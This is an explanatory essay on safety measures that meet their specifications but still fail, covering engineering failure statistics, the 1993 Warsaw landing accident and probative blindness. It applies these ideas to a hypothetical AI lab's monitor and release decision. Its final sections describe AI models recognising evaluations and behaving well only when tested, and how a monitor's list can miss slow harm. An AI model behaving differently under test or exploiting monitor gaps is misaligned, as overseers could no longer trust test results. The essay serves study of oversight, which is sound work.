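# Safety measures that fail unnoticed, and the decision to take an irreversible step

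## What does it mean for a safety measure to work as intended and still fail?

A safety measure is anything people put in place to prevent or limit a harm, such as a relief valve, a test, an alarm, an operating procedure or a way of training a machine-learning system. Its specification is its designers' written statement of what it should do. A measure can meet its specification and still fail to prevent the harm. For example, a smoke alarm may have to sound at a certain loudness once smoke reaches its sensor, but an alarm that does this perfectly will still not wake a deaf sleeper. Safety engineers have studied this problem for decades, mostly in aircraft, chemical plants and cars. It also matters to decision theory, because anyone who makes an irreversible decision relies on safety measures that nobody will be able to repair afterwards.

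People easily confuse three questions about a safety measure: whether it meets its specification, whether the specification covers the danger, and whether anyone would know if either answer were no.

In September 1993 an airliner landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its computer-controlled brakes did not engage for nine seconds after touchdown because the software still classed the aircraft as airborne. A safety feature also blocked reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft on the ground but is catastrophic in flight. The aircraft overran the runway, struck a bank of earth and burned. Two sections of the textbook *Software Engineering*, O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements* and *12.2 Safety requirements*, describe the accident and the inquiry. The investigators found no errors in the program. It had followed its specification, but the specification's writers had left out the rare situation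 in which the aircraft landed. The block on reverse thrust was a sensible safety measure, and it worked as designed.

Rushby (2020) explains in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that commercial aviation certification uses one set of guidelines to check whether software is correct against its requirements, and another to check whether those requirements make the aircraft safe. An engineer with nearly forty years in the field, writing in Communications of the ACM, attributes almost all the problems to the requirements. None of the hundreds of software-related accidents this engineer has seen came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements.

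That is one person's reading of the reports, and it defines a flaw in the requirements broadly. The column also attributes faulty program logic to inadequate requirements, and with some effort one can describe nearly any bug that way. But even a much weaker version of the claim would matter for testing, because a test compares software with its requirements. If the requirements omit a danger, we should expect the software to pass every test even though the danger remains.

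It is also impossible to tell from the measure alone whether its specification covers the danger. The same column gives the example of inertial reference software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

The car industry eventually wrote a separate standard for such cases because its main one, ISO 26262, dealt only with malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers the risk from a specification or level of performance that falls short even though every part is working. A note to the definitions in ISO's 2021 draft adds that this shortfall can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life. A hidden failure caused by a broken part gives no sign until someone tests the measure or needs it, but if the specification is at fault, even a test may not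 reveal the failure.

### A laboratory and its monitor

Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to release an AI system it has built. The system now runs on the laboratory's own computers, where staff can switch it off or change it. After release, copies will run on machines outside the laboratory's control, and nobody will be able to recall them. The director relies on a monitor, a second program that scans a log of everything the system does and raises an alarm at any action on a list: copying itself elsewhere, obtaining passwords, or altering the log. Staff have planted these actions in the log many times, in many disguises, and the monitor has flagged every one. It has also passed every other check.

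The planted actions are good evidence that the monitor meets its specification, but they give the director little evidence about whether the list is long enough. Perhaps the real danger is that the system will give its users slightly bad advice, year after year, until they can no longer manage without it. No single piece of advice is on the list, so the monitor would correctly never raise an alarm. Since the staff drew their test actions from the same list, no amount of that testing would have revealed the problem, and somebody would have had to think of it some other way.

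Engineers use the term "failure mode" for a particular way a measure can fail to prevent the harm. If the monitor skipped very long log entries, a careful tester could find that failure mode by working from the specification. The bad advice is also a failure mode, but a tester working from the specification would never look for it.

### Flaws that someone has raised, and flaws that nobody has

In the months before the decision, people will raise possible flaws in the monitor. An *answered flaw* is one that the staff have since fixed or ruled out. An *open flaw* is one that nobody has yet fixed or ruled out. An *undiscovered flaw* is a real flaw that nobody making or reviewing the decision has thought of.

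These definitions are not quite parallel. An open flaw may turn out to be no flaw at all, whereas an undiscovered flaw is real by definition. The director can ask for a list of the open flaws and get one; nobody can supply a list of the undiscovered ones. (A mistaken answer to an old worry also counts as an undiscovered flaw, for as long as nobody notices the mistake.)

Car engineers use a similar division for traffic situations, sorting them by whether the designers know of them and whether the car can handle them. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied it to a generic car that drives itself on the highway while a person stands ready to take over. Where lane markings are missing, a common design has the car follow the vehicle in front. Using the categories in a US database of fatal crashes, they saw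 that the vehicle in front might itself be swerving. A car that followed it would swerve too, while doing what its designers intended. This flaw is undiscovered if the design team has not thought of it, open once somebody writes it down, and answered if the proposed remedy works (checking the leading vehicle's path against nearby landmarks).

For this one imaginary car, they identified 59 potential triggers arising from the limits of sensors, software and other parts of the system, and 22 more from foreseeable misuse. The specialists they interviewed still agreed that engineers are unlikely ever to identify every situation that is both unknown and unsafe. This is a professional opinion rather than a measurement, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure situations that no one has identified.

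A flaw counts as undiscovered if the people making or reviewing the decision don't know about it, even if someone else does. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, expects company leaders and policymakers to hold back an AI system while problems appear unsolved on the information they have. Problems that are obscure or in a common blind spot don't delay deployment. Dai concludes that work on the visible problems can do harm, because solving them brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the others.

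Dai's argument depends on visible problems stopping a launch, and often they do not. A commenter on Dai's post doubts this "halt assumption", pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the Space Shuttle had over 3,000 waivers at any time, each permitting flight despite a potential problem that engineers had not completely resolved. The Shuttle had a little over 4,000 components in the most critical classes. Dai therefore probably overestimates how much known flaws cause delays, but an undiscovered flaw gives the people in charge no reason to delay.

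Now suppose that every worry about the monitor has an answer, and the director hands the file to a reviewer. The file will probably take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewer looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in the case, and finds none. The tempting argument runs:

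1. Every flaw that anyone has raised has an answer.
2. Therefore the monitor has no flaws.

This argument is invalid without the further premise that if the monitor had a flaw, someone would have raised it. The answers in the file do not support that premise, however good they are. Only facts about the search could support it: who looked, for how long, by what methods, and how often similar searches have missed something.

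A reviewer who sees no open flaws therefore can't tell from the file whether there are none or whether nobody has found them. Rushby wants a safety case to be so well justified that no new information would make us give it up, but adds that "more realistically" we should be unable to imagine any such information. A safety case can meet the second standard and still have many flaws that nobody has imagined, such as the bad advice in the laboratory example.

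### Steps that nobody can take back

How much an undiscovered flaw matters depends on what people can do once they learn of it. Let *p* be the probability that the monitor has such a flaw. If the staff can still withdraw the system, the flaw does harm *h* each month until somebody notices it after *t* months, and then costs *r* to repair, so the expected loss is *p*(*ht* + *r*). If nobody can withdraw the system or repair what it has done, the expected loss is *pV*, where *V* is the value of everything the flaw eventually destroys. If *p* is one in a hundred, the laboratory faces a 1% chance of some bad months and an expensive repair in the first case, and a 1% chance of losing *V*, which may be very large, in the second.

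A flaw that people can correct may still do serious harm, because the harm accumulates until they discover it. Some of that harm, such as a death, may be irreversible even if the system can still be withdrawn.

Dulac and colleagues observe that nobody has to predict every cause of a ship's sinking to provide lifeboats. Unlike the monitor, the laboratory's power to recall the system likewise helps against flaws that nobody has listed, provided that someone notices in time. After the final stage, the laboratory can no longer recall the system and must depend mostly on measures whose designers had to know what to look for.

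The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can reverse a decision or repair its harm. It can come well before the harm. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo dates a takeover by AI systems to the day on which the people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, possibly years before any such system holds political power. In one of his cases, the dangerous system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and there is too little time to convince other developers of the risk before they build and release their own. He allows that people may lose this ability gradually over several years. The date also depends on whose ability one considers. A government can seize data centres, so it may still be able to act after a laboratory has lost control of its system. In the example, the stage in question is the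 last at which anyone can do anything.

One fair objection is that "irreversible" marks no real category, and the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) takes it seriously in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. For example, a couple who spend July in Greece cannot have that July back. Much of what people call irreversible is only expensive to undo, and even a lost forest can return at a price. Perhaps, then, acts differ only in how much they cost to undo. Manson (2007) also separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement.

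At the end of the continuum, however, are steps that no amount of money can reverse. As Sunstein also notes, no payment brings back the people whom air pollution has killed. If the laboratory could retrieve every copy of its system by compensating thousands of customers, the step would be expensive to reverse, and the director could treat the compensation as a large *r*. If copies run where nobody can find them, there is no *r* to estimate, and the step is irreversible in principle. In between are cases where recall is possible in theory but nobody would ever agree to pay for it. For the director's purposes these also count as irreversible, because the flaw does the same damage.

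A permanent change justifies caution only if it is also large and for the worse. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but which people take no special precautions to prevent. He also argues that every option in a choice can carry irreversible losses. Measures against climate change, for example, may increase dependence on nuclear power, which threatens irreversible harms of its own.

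Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If the laboratory's system would help to cure a disease, the deaths of patients during a delay are as irreversible as any harm a flawed system might do. Those deaths, which continue every year, are the background risk of the delay. They have to be weighed against option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open because something may be learned before it must be made. But nobody can wait until all doubt is gone. Dulac and colleagues argue that if operators had to resolve all uncertainty before use, most high-risk systems would have to shut down, and important services with them.

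The director's monitor has passed every check and has no known flaws left to fix. Further checking may lower the probability of undiscovered flaws but will never bring it to zero, and something is lost with each year spent checking. How much should the possibility of undiscovered flaws count in the decision to go ahead?

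## How can a safety measure fail without anyone noticing?

How much weight to give undiscovered flaws depends partly on how easily a safety measure can fail without any sign. Engineers in the chemical industry have had to quantify this. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe a storage tank that an ordinary control system keeps at the right level. If that system fails and liquid keeps flowing in, a separate safety system with its own level sensor and shutdown valve is meant to stop the flow. Suppose the shutdown valve has rusted open. The ordinary controls still work, so the tank fills and empties normally, and nobody finds out about the valve until someone tests it or the tank starts to overflow.

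### Faults that stay dormant until the measure is needed

Automatic checks reveal some failures at once. If a sensor's signal goes dead, for example, the control room gets a warning. Lundteigen and Rausand expect staff to repair such a failure within a few hours on average, if they can reach the equipment and have spare parts. Until then, the operators know they have no protection and can stop filling the tank. Automatic checks miss other dangerous failures. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls these "undetected". They can last for months while the operators carry on as if the valve worked.

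The chance that the valve is out of action when an emergency comes is its probability of failure on demand. Let *λ* be the yearly rate of dangerous undetected failures, and suppose that staff test the valve every *T* years and repair whatever they find. At a time *t* after the last test, the probability that the valve has failed is 1 − exp(−*λt*). This is very nearly *λt* as long as *λt* is small; Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, use the approximation below 0.1. So the probability starts at zero after each test and climbs in almost a straight line to *λT* just before the next one. An emergency could come at any point along that line, and its average height is

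(1/*T*) ∫ *λt* d*t*, taken from 0 to *T*, = *λT*/2.

On average, a valve that has 0.02 dangerous failures a year and is tested yearly will fail to close in about one emergency in a hundred.

The same 0.01 is also the average share of time the valve is out of action, or about 88 hours a year. But in 49 years out of 50 the valve works all year, and in the remaining year it is out of action for six months on average before a test reveals the failure.

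Nearly every test therefore ends in a pass. For a component with a slightly lower failure rate than this valve, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that about 56 yearly tests will go by before one finds a failure. Operators of a plant with 25 such components can expect to find a failure about every second year, but a plant with only one may well close down before a test finds any.

The formula also shows how much depends on how often the operator tests the system. Green and Bell give the example of a system with an average probability of failure on demand of 0.007 when it is tested yearly. If the operator tests it every ten years instead, the probability rises to 0.07. The equipment breaks down no more often, but each fault goes undetected for longer.

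### Failure modes that the test cannot reveal

All of this assumes that the test finds every dangerous fault, which according to HSE it sometimes doesn't. Some plants use canisters of powder to suppress explosions, and testing a canister would destroy it. Staff can't test certain other components in the usual way while the process is running, or without exposing themselves to toxic materials or high pressure. Sometimes the test method is too weak, as in Green and Bell's example of a technician who doesn't check that a valve has closed fully.

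Engineers call the fraction of dangerous undetected failures that a test can find its coverage, *C*. The failures it can find arise at a rate of *Cλ*, and each test clears them, so they contribute *CλT*/2 to the average. The others arise at a rate of (1 − *C*)*λ*, and no test ever clears them. They accumulate until someone replaces or rebuilds the valve, so for them the interval that counts is the whole service life, *L*. Control Global's *SIS* (2018), an article in the trade press by the engineer William Mostia, adds the two parts together:

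average probability of failure on demand ≈ *CλT*/2 + (1 − *C*)*λL*/2.

The table compares four ways of testing the same valve, assuming 0.02 dangerous failures a year and 20 years of service.

| Test interval | Coverage | Contribution of failures the test can find | Contribution of failures the test misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 100% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| One year | 90% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
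| One month | 90% | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| One year | 95% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

If a yearly test misses a tenth of failures, the probability that the valve won't work is almost three times what it would be if the test caught them all. The missed tenth adds more than twice as much to that probability as the other nine tenths, because those failures can build up over 20 years instead of one. With this test, the missed failures contribute more than the rest for any service life over nine years.

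Testing more often does little about this. Testing monthly instead of yearly takes twelve times the work and still leaves a total of 0.021, and even constant testing could not bring it below 0.020. A yearly test that missed half as much would do slightly better than the monthly one. Control Global warns against repeating the same incomplete test more often to meet a safety target. A plant can often reach its target on paper this way, but the untested failure modes remain.

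The average also hides an increase in the valve's probability of failure on demand, from about 0.010 in the first year to about 0.048 by the twentieth. The test records would not show this increase. The test misses some failures, so the valve passes as often in its twentieth year as in its first.

Coverage is the least reliable number in the formula. Manufacturers usually calculate it by listing the device's dangerous failure modes, assigning each one a percentage and combining the results. Plant engineers then have to adjust it for local conditions, such as a liquid that clogs pipes, and the result, according to Control Global, is commonly "simply an educated guess". The list also omits any failure mode that nobody has thought of, which makes the calculated coverage too high unless the test happens to catch that failure anyway. The engineers may believe that the second row of the table applies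 when the true coverage is 70%, which would put the total at 0.067.

### A specification that leaves out the dangerous case

In the examples so far, part of the safety measure has broken. Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, had no such fault. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) found the aircraft serviceable, though three of its main tyres had lost much of their tread.

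An A320 slows down on a runway using spoilers, reverse thrust from its engines, and wheel brakes. The spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. To prevent reverse thrust in flight, the aircraft's logic allowed it only once the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both main gears. The pilots could not override either restriction. The wheel brakes worked only if the wheels were turning at 80% of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer.

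Other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, on the approach to Warsaw. The crew added speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, and came in over the runway nearly 30 knots above the normal reference speed. They didn't act on a cockpit display showing a tailwind well over the permitted 10 knots. To counter a crosswind, they held the aircraft banked to the right, so the right landing gear touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway.

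The crew took this for a full landing and tried to brake. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reverse thrust unlocked only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed the forces to explain the delay. When the nose wheel touched down at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying about 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear, too little to compress both main legs. With so little weight on them, the worn tyres slid on a film of water and didn't spin fast enough to meet the wheel-speed conditions either. Raising the spoilers normally removes the lift, but they stayed locked until most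 of the excess lift had died away by itself. Leyman calculates that even a wings-level landing would have meant a delay of about four seconds.

The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions as the cause and listed the aircraft's design among the factors that affected their actions. According to a synopsis from the University of Bielefeld, Leyman had once been responsible for the A320's landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, so he had some reason to defend the design, but his figures implicate both the design and the crew's speed. He estimates that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop. Without the delay, it would have needed 2,745 metres and would just have stopped in time. If the crew had kept within Lufthansa's limit on extra speed, it would have needed 2,700 metres. He sees no point in singling out one cause.

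His analysis also shows how the danger went unnoticed. The braking logic could handle up to about 23 knots of extra speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots in windshear, which left a margin of eight. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left a margin of three in winds that might reach 30 knots. The software met its specification, and the airline's rule looks sensible by itself. A reviewer would have seen the problem only by comparing the specification with Lufthansa's manual and considering a fast landing in a storm.

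The formula for failure on demand doesn't help here, because no part breaks. The failure rate *λ* is zero, and the locks would pass any test in a hangar. The risk depends on how often a landing falls outside the cases that the specification's writers had in mind, and an average over all landings understates it. Excess speed and standing water both lengthen the distance an aircraft needs to stop, and at Warsaw they also kept the spoilers and reverse thrust locked. The measure was therefore most likely to fail on landings with no runway to spare.

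There is also no obvious fix. The Commission recommended that the manufacturer look into an emergency override, but an override would bring back some of the danger that the locks are meant to prevent. Leyman had heard informally that Airbus later changed the logic so that the plane loses part of its lift immediately on touchdown.

### One cause that disables several measures

An operator who doesn't trust one valve can install a second in the same line, so that either can stop the flow. If each fails in one emergency out of a hundred, both will fail together more often than the one in ten thousand you get by multiplying the two probabilities.

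A small part of the difference comes from the timing of the tests. If staff test both valves on the same day each year, the probability that both have failed at time *t* is (*λt*)², which averages (*λT*)²/3, or 0.00013, over the interval. Each valve is most likely to have failed just before its next test, and with same-day testing those times coincide. Testing the valves six months apart removes this effect.

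Multiplying also assumes that the valves fail independently, and this assumption does much more damage. Both may depend on the same power supply. The same liquid may corrode them, or the same technician may follow the same mistaken instruction on both. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The simplest model of it, which Lundteigen and Rausand use, assumes that a fraction *β* of all dangerous undetected failures strike every valve at once, while the rest occur independently. The shared failures behave like those of one extra component that nobody can duplicate, so for two valves the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

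((1 − *β*)*λT*)²/3 + *βλT*/2.

If *β* is 10%, the independent failures contribute 0.0001 and the shared ones 0.001. The second valve makes the tank about nine times safer, which is well worth having, but it would make the tank a hundred times safer if all failures were independent. A third valve would add almost nothing, because the shared failures would still contribute 0.001. In a similar exercise by Lundteigen and Rausand, two of three pressure sensors must work. *β* is again 10%, and shared causes account for about 87% of the total.

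The 10% is an assumption, and the model is crude, since a real shared cause might disable only two of the three valves. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the details. Once a few measures are in place, most of the chance that they all fail comes from causes they share.

The Warsaw landing is another example. The aircraft could brake with spoilers, reverse thrust and wheel brakes, and the spoilers could unlock in two ways. But the wings were carrying most of the weight and the runway was covered in water. The light load on the wheels left the shock absorbers extended, which locked the spoilers and reverse thrust. It also let the tyres slide on the water, which kept the spoilers from unlocking the second way and delayed the wheel brakes. Multiplying three small failure probabilities, one for each system, would have badly underestimated the chance of having no brakes for nine seconds.

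### How far the comparison with AI holds

Much of this also applies to the laboratory and its monitor. If the monitor raises no alarm, there may be nothing to report, or the monitor may have stopped reading the log. The actions that staff plant in the log are a proof test, but the test does not cover slow bad advice. The danger from that advice therefore lasts as long as the system is in service, however often staff repeat the test.

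Shared causes may be an even bigger problem here than in a chemical plant. Suppose the director adds a second monitor, written by a different team but using the same list of forbidden actions. The second monitor would help against programming mistakes, which the two teams would probably make in different places. But *β* is 1 for the bad advice, so the second monitor adds no protection against it.

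Engineers estimate industrial failure rates from large populations of similar parts. In one of Green and Bell's examples, they follow 750 devices of the same type, in the same conditions, for ten years. They count 52 failures, of which 14 are dangerous. Dividing 14 by 7,500 device-years gives a rate of about 0.002 dangerous failures per device per year. With fewer than ten failures, Green and Bell would not trust simple division and would use other statistical methods.

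The laboratory has one monitor, a program that its staff change whenever they find something to improve. Running 750 copies of it would not produce the same kind of evidence as testing many valves of one type, because identical copies will all miss the same thing. Valves of one type rust at different times, so each is a partly separate trial.

A yearly rate also fits the monitor badly. The formula assumes that the valve works when installed and develops faults over time. Software doesn't wear out, and if the monitor's list is too short, it was too short from the first day. Control Global mentions that hardware can also arrive with a fault that appears only under certain conditions and that the buyer's test won't catch. Such faults are a side issue for plant equipment but probably the usual case for software. The risk from the monitor then depends less on its age than on how often the AI system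 does something the list leaves out, and nobody has a table of rates for that.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that an AI system might respond to being tested, which a valve does not. A valve that closes in a test does so for the same mechanical reasons as it would in an emergency, and an engineer can measure any difference between the two occasions, such as a lower pressure. An AI system might be able to tell a test from real use and behave well only in the test. The test's coverage of that failure mode is zero, so the staff could run it every hour for 20 years without making the system any safer.

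## When is a passed test evidence of safety?

If a flawed system is certain to pass a test, passing it is no evidence of safety. Most tests provide some evidence, so the director needs to know how much. A pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that the system would probably have failed if the danger had been present. Statisticians, epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) and philosophers of science each have a version of this principle, and the versions sometimes disagree.

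Suppose that one in ten systems like the laboratory's has a serious flaw, and that a sound system passes the test 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 are sound, and 891 of those pass. If flawed systems pass 20% of the time, 20 of the 100 flawed ones also pass. A pass then lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 20 in 911, or about 2%. But with a test that flawed systems pass 95% of the time, 95 of them pass, and a pass lowers the chance only to 95 in 986, or about 9.6%. This second test misses more flaws, yet its record looks better because more systems pass it.

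Bayes's theorem gives the general rule:

odds of a flaw after a pass = odds before × P(pass | flaw) / P(pass | no flaw).

Here P(pass | flaw) is the probability of a pass if there is a flaw, and the fraction is called the likelihood ratio. The odds of a flaw start at 1 to 9. Passing the first test, which has a ratio of about 0.20, changes the odds to about 1 to 45. Passing the second test instead, which has a ratio of about 0.96, changes them to about 1 to 9.4. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

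Repeating the second test usually adds little, because whatever let a flawed system pass once will still be there the next day. If the staff's test actions never include bad advice, the 95 flawed systems that passed once will pass every time, and the chance of a flaw will still be 9.6% after twenty passes. It would fall to about 4.6% if each run instead gave a flawed system an independent 5% chance of failing. The staff would do better to run one test of a different kind. If half of the 95 flawed systems would fail it, a single pass would bring the chance down to about 5%.

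### Sensitivity and severe testing

Epistemologists call a belief sensitive if you would not hold it were it false. *The safe, the sensitive, and the severely tested* (Gardiner and Zaharatos, 2022) describes a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard. Officials pick one of the hundred arbitrarily and prosecute him. He is 99% likely to be guilty, but the evidence against him would be the same if he were the one who refused to join in. Similarly, a director who believes the system is sound because nine in ten such systems are sound would believe the same thing if this system were unsound, and a director who relies on the 95% test is not much better off.

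Sensitivity is a yes-or-no condition, and it considers fewer possible flaws than the likelihood ratio does. Philosophers usually take "if it were false" to refer to the situations where the belief is false but as little else as possible has changed. Suppose the smallest change that would have made the monitor flawed is a programming error, which the tests would have exposed. The director's belief in the monitor is then sensitive, even though no test would have exposed a list that was too short. The likelihood ratio accounts for every way the monitor could be flawed, weighted by its probability, so it is the better guide when an unlikely flaw could do enormous damage.

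In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing, which comes from statistics, a claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. Gardiner and Zaharatos illustrate this with a wrestler who wants to know whether she has gained less than five pounds. Trying on her jeans is a poor test, because she could easily have gained more and still fit into them. A set of scales is a much better test, and checking a second set as well would be better still.

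A test is severe only in relation to a particular claim, so the same data can test one claim well and another badly. In another of their examples, a manufacturer compares 30 refrigerators with a modified motor to 30 without it. The modified ones use 0.22 kilowatts less on average, a statistically significant difference. But the change pays for itself only if it saves at least 0.5 kilowatts, and the severity for the claim that it saves that much is close to zero. Likewise, the laboratory's planted actions severely test the claim that the monitor meets its specification, but not the claim that the system is safe to release.

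Severity also leaves out the prior probability, which is its biggest difference from the Bayesian version. Gardiner and Zaharatos give the example of a disease that one person in a thousand has, and a test that detects 99% of cases and gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has passed a test they would probably have failed if healthy, but still has only about a 2% chance of having the disease. Similarly, if half of all systems like the laboratory's were flawed, a pass on the better test would leave a 17% chance of a flaw instead of 2%, although the test would be just as severe.

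The director has to weigh a possible loss by its probability, not just its severity. Doing so is still useful when nobody trusts the prior, because it shows which claims the staff have examined.

Gardiner and Zaharatos try to combine these ideas by proposing that evidence supports a conclusion only if it rules out the relevant errors. They count an error as relevant if it could easily have happened, and as ruled out if the evidence would have been different had the error occurred. They treat Mayo's severity as a detailed version of this second condition.

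This is a sensible way to organise a review. The reviewer lists the possible errors, then checks whether the tests would have exposed each one. But undiscovered flaws won't be on the list. Some philosophers also deny that there is any objective measure of how easily something could have happened.

### Safety checks that cannot reveal danger

Engineers also have a term for this problem, "probative blindness". *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses it for safety activities that give people confidence out of proportion to what the activities reveal about real problems. The term applies to particular checks on particular occasions, since people can use the same technique well or badly. The paper's examples come from official reports on four disasters or near-disasters.

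In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s after short circuits inside single cells. The manufacturer had scanned every battery for debris and for wrinkles in the windings, and had rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either defect, so a battery was equally likely to pass with or without them (a likelihood ratio of 1). The manufacturer had also driven a nail through a cell, in a test that it documented only once, and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. Thales, which designed the battery system, relied on that conclusion. Boeing reviewed Thales's analysis and the regulator reviewed Boeing's, but all the support these reviews seemed to add came from the same nail test.

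In 2010, a test on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig correctly showed that cement had not sealed the well, but the crew decided that the well had passed. They had lowered the pressure in the drill pipe, where it should have stayed low if the seal was good. It rose in all three attempts. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", meaning that fluid around the pipe was squeezing it. They then ran another version of the test on a smaller pipe and accepted that result, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out, killing 11 people.

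Before the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, a NASA report estimated a 1% chance that insulating foam would break off a particular part of the fuel tank. Its calculation treated flights with no record of foam loss as flights with no foam loss. Investigators later put the chance at about 10%. In 2003, a piece of foam from that part of the tank fatally damaged Columbia's wing.

The fourth case is an Australian government scheme to insulate homes, in which four installers died. Industry representatives had warned officials about electrocution and poor training. After several risk workshops, the scheme's official list of risks left out training and workplace safety. Auditors mostly checked paperwork for fraud.

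Rae and Alexander identify blind checks by looking for those that were supposed to be informative but changed nobody's mind. They exclude checks that nobody carried out, checks that alarmed people who then failed to act, and activities that nobody expected to reveal anything, such as poster campaigns. They also don't count a check as blind merely because people end up with a false belief, which they can usually recognise only in hindsight. A check can be blind because the analyst makes a mistake, or because the analyst finds the problem but colleagues blame the test, demand stronger proof of bad news than of good news, or drop the uncertainty from their summary.

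That criterion is too broad. When a sound system passes a demanding test as everyone expected, nobody changes their mind much, even though the test could have caught an unsound system. A better criterion is whether the check would have revealed a danger if there had been one, which Rae and Alexander also treat as the central issue.

Deepwater Horizon shows that the strength of a passed test as evidence of safety depends on the people who interpret the results as well as on the instruments. Suppose flawed systems fail the laboratory's better test 80% of the time, but staff explain away half of all failures. They will then record a pass for 60% of flawed systems, and a recorded pass will lower the chance of a flaw to about 6%, instead of the 2% it would reach if staff accepted every failure.

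In all four cases, people already believed the system was safe, and they wanted certainty. They judged a check by whether it complied with the rules, or counted it a success if they found nothing. Some lacked the skill or staff to check properly, or worked apart from the designers and operators. Others had no time or money left to fix any problems they might find.

Rae and Alexander call these conditions hypotheses, and they are right to be cautious. They chose only cases that had ended badly, and they think most organisations working on safety-critical systems may have the same conditions. They would therefore probably have found these conditions in the four cases whether or not the conditions cause blindness. A test of the hypotheses would compare organisations that have had accidents with others that haven't.

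### What AI safety benchmarks look for

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by whether people know of the risk and whether they understand it. They classed 170 as covering risks that people know of and understand, such as offensive language or familiar tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. Another 33 covered risks that people expect but don't fully understand, often by searching for new versions of a known attack. Five covered problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but that safety testers tend to overlook, and only two touched on risks that nobody had foreseen.

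The exact numbers depend on judgement, and the team describes them as indicative trends. The team searched for papers by keyword and read them in batches until new ones added nothing to the analysis. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the coding.

The figure of two also overstates the problem. A benchmark's designers have to decide in advance what to score, so they can hardly include a danger that nobody has imagined, and once someone has imagined it, a benchmark that tests for it belongs in another category. It is more useful to compare the 170 benchmarks that mostly check for familiar failures with the 33 that look for new ones.

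Yu and colleagues also found that 143 of the 210 use single exchanges with a model. None of those 143 would detect advice that does harm only over several years.

### When the system recognises the test

A pass is even weaker evidence if the AI system can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to measure whether a model recognizes a test. Researchers can ask the model whether an exchange was a test, search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity.

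Most published figures come from the written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 model through a stage of training meant to make it more capable. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of responses in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training. Apollo Research and OpenAI first reported this result in September 2025. The training included no alignment tests. On tests of ability the share stayed at zero, so the model had not simply started mentioning alignment tests everywhere.

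Later figures are much higher. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models on a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real programming work. The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within months.

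These percentages vary widely with the model and the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), six open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered questions from MASK, an honesty test. At least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 answers contained no sign of recognition.

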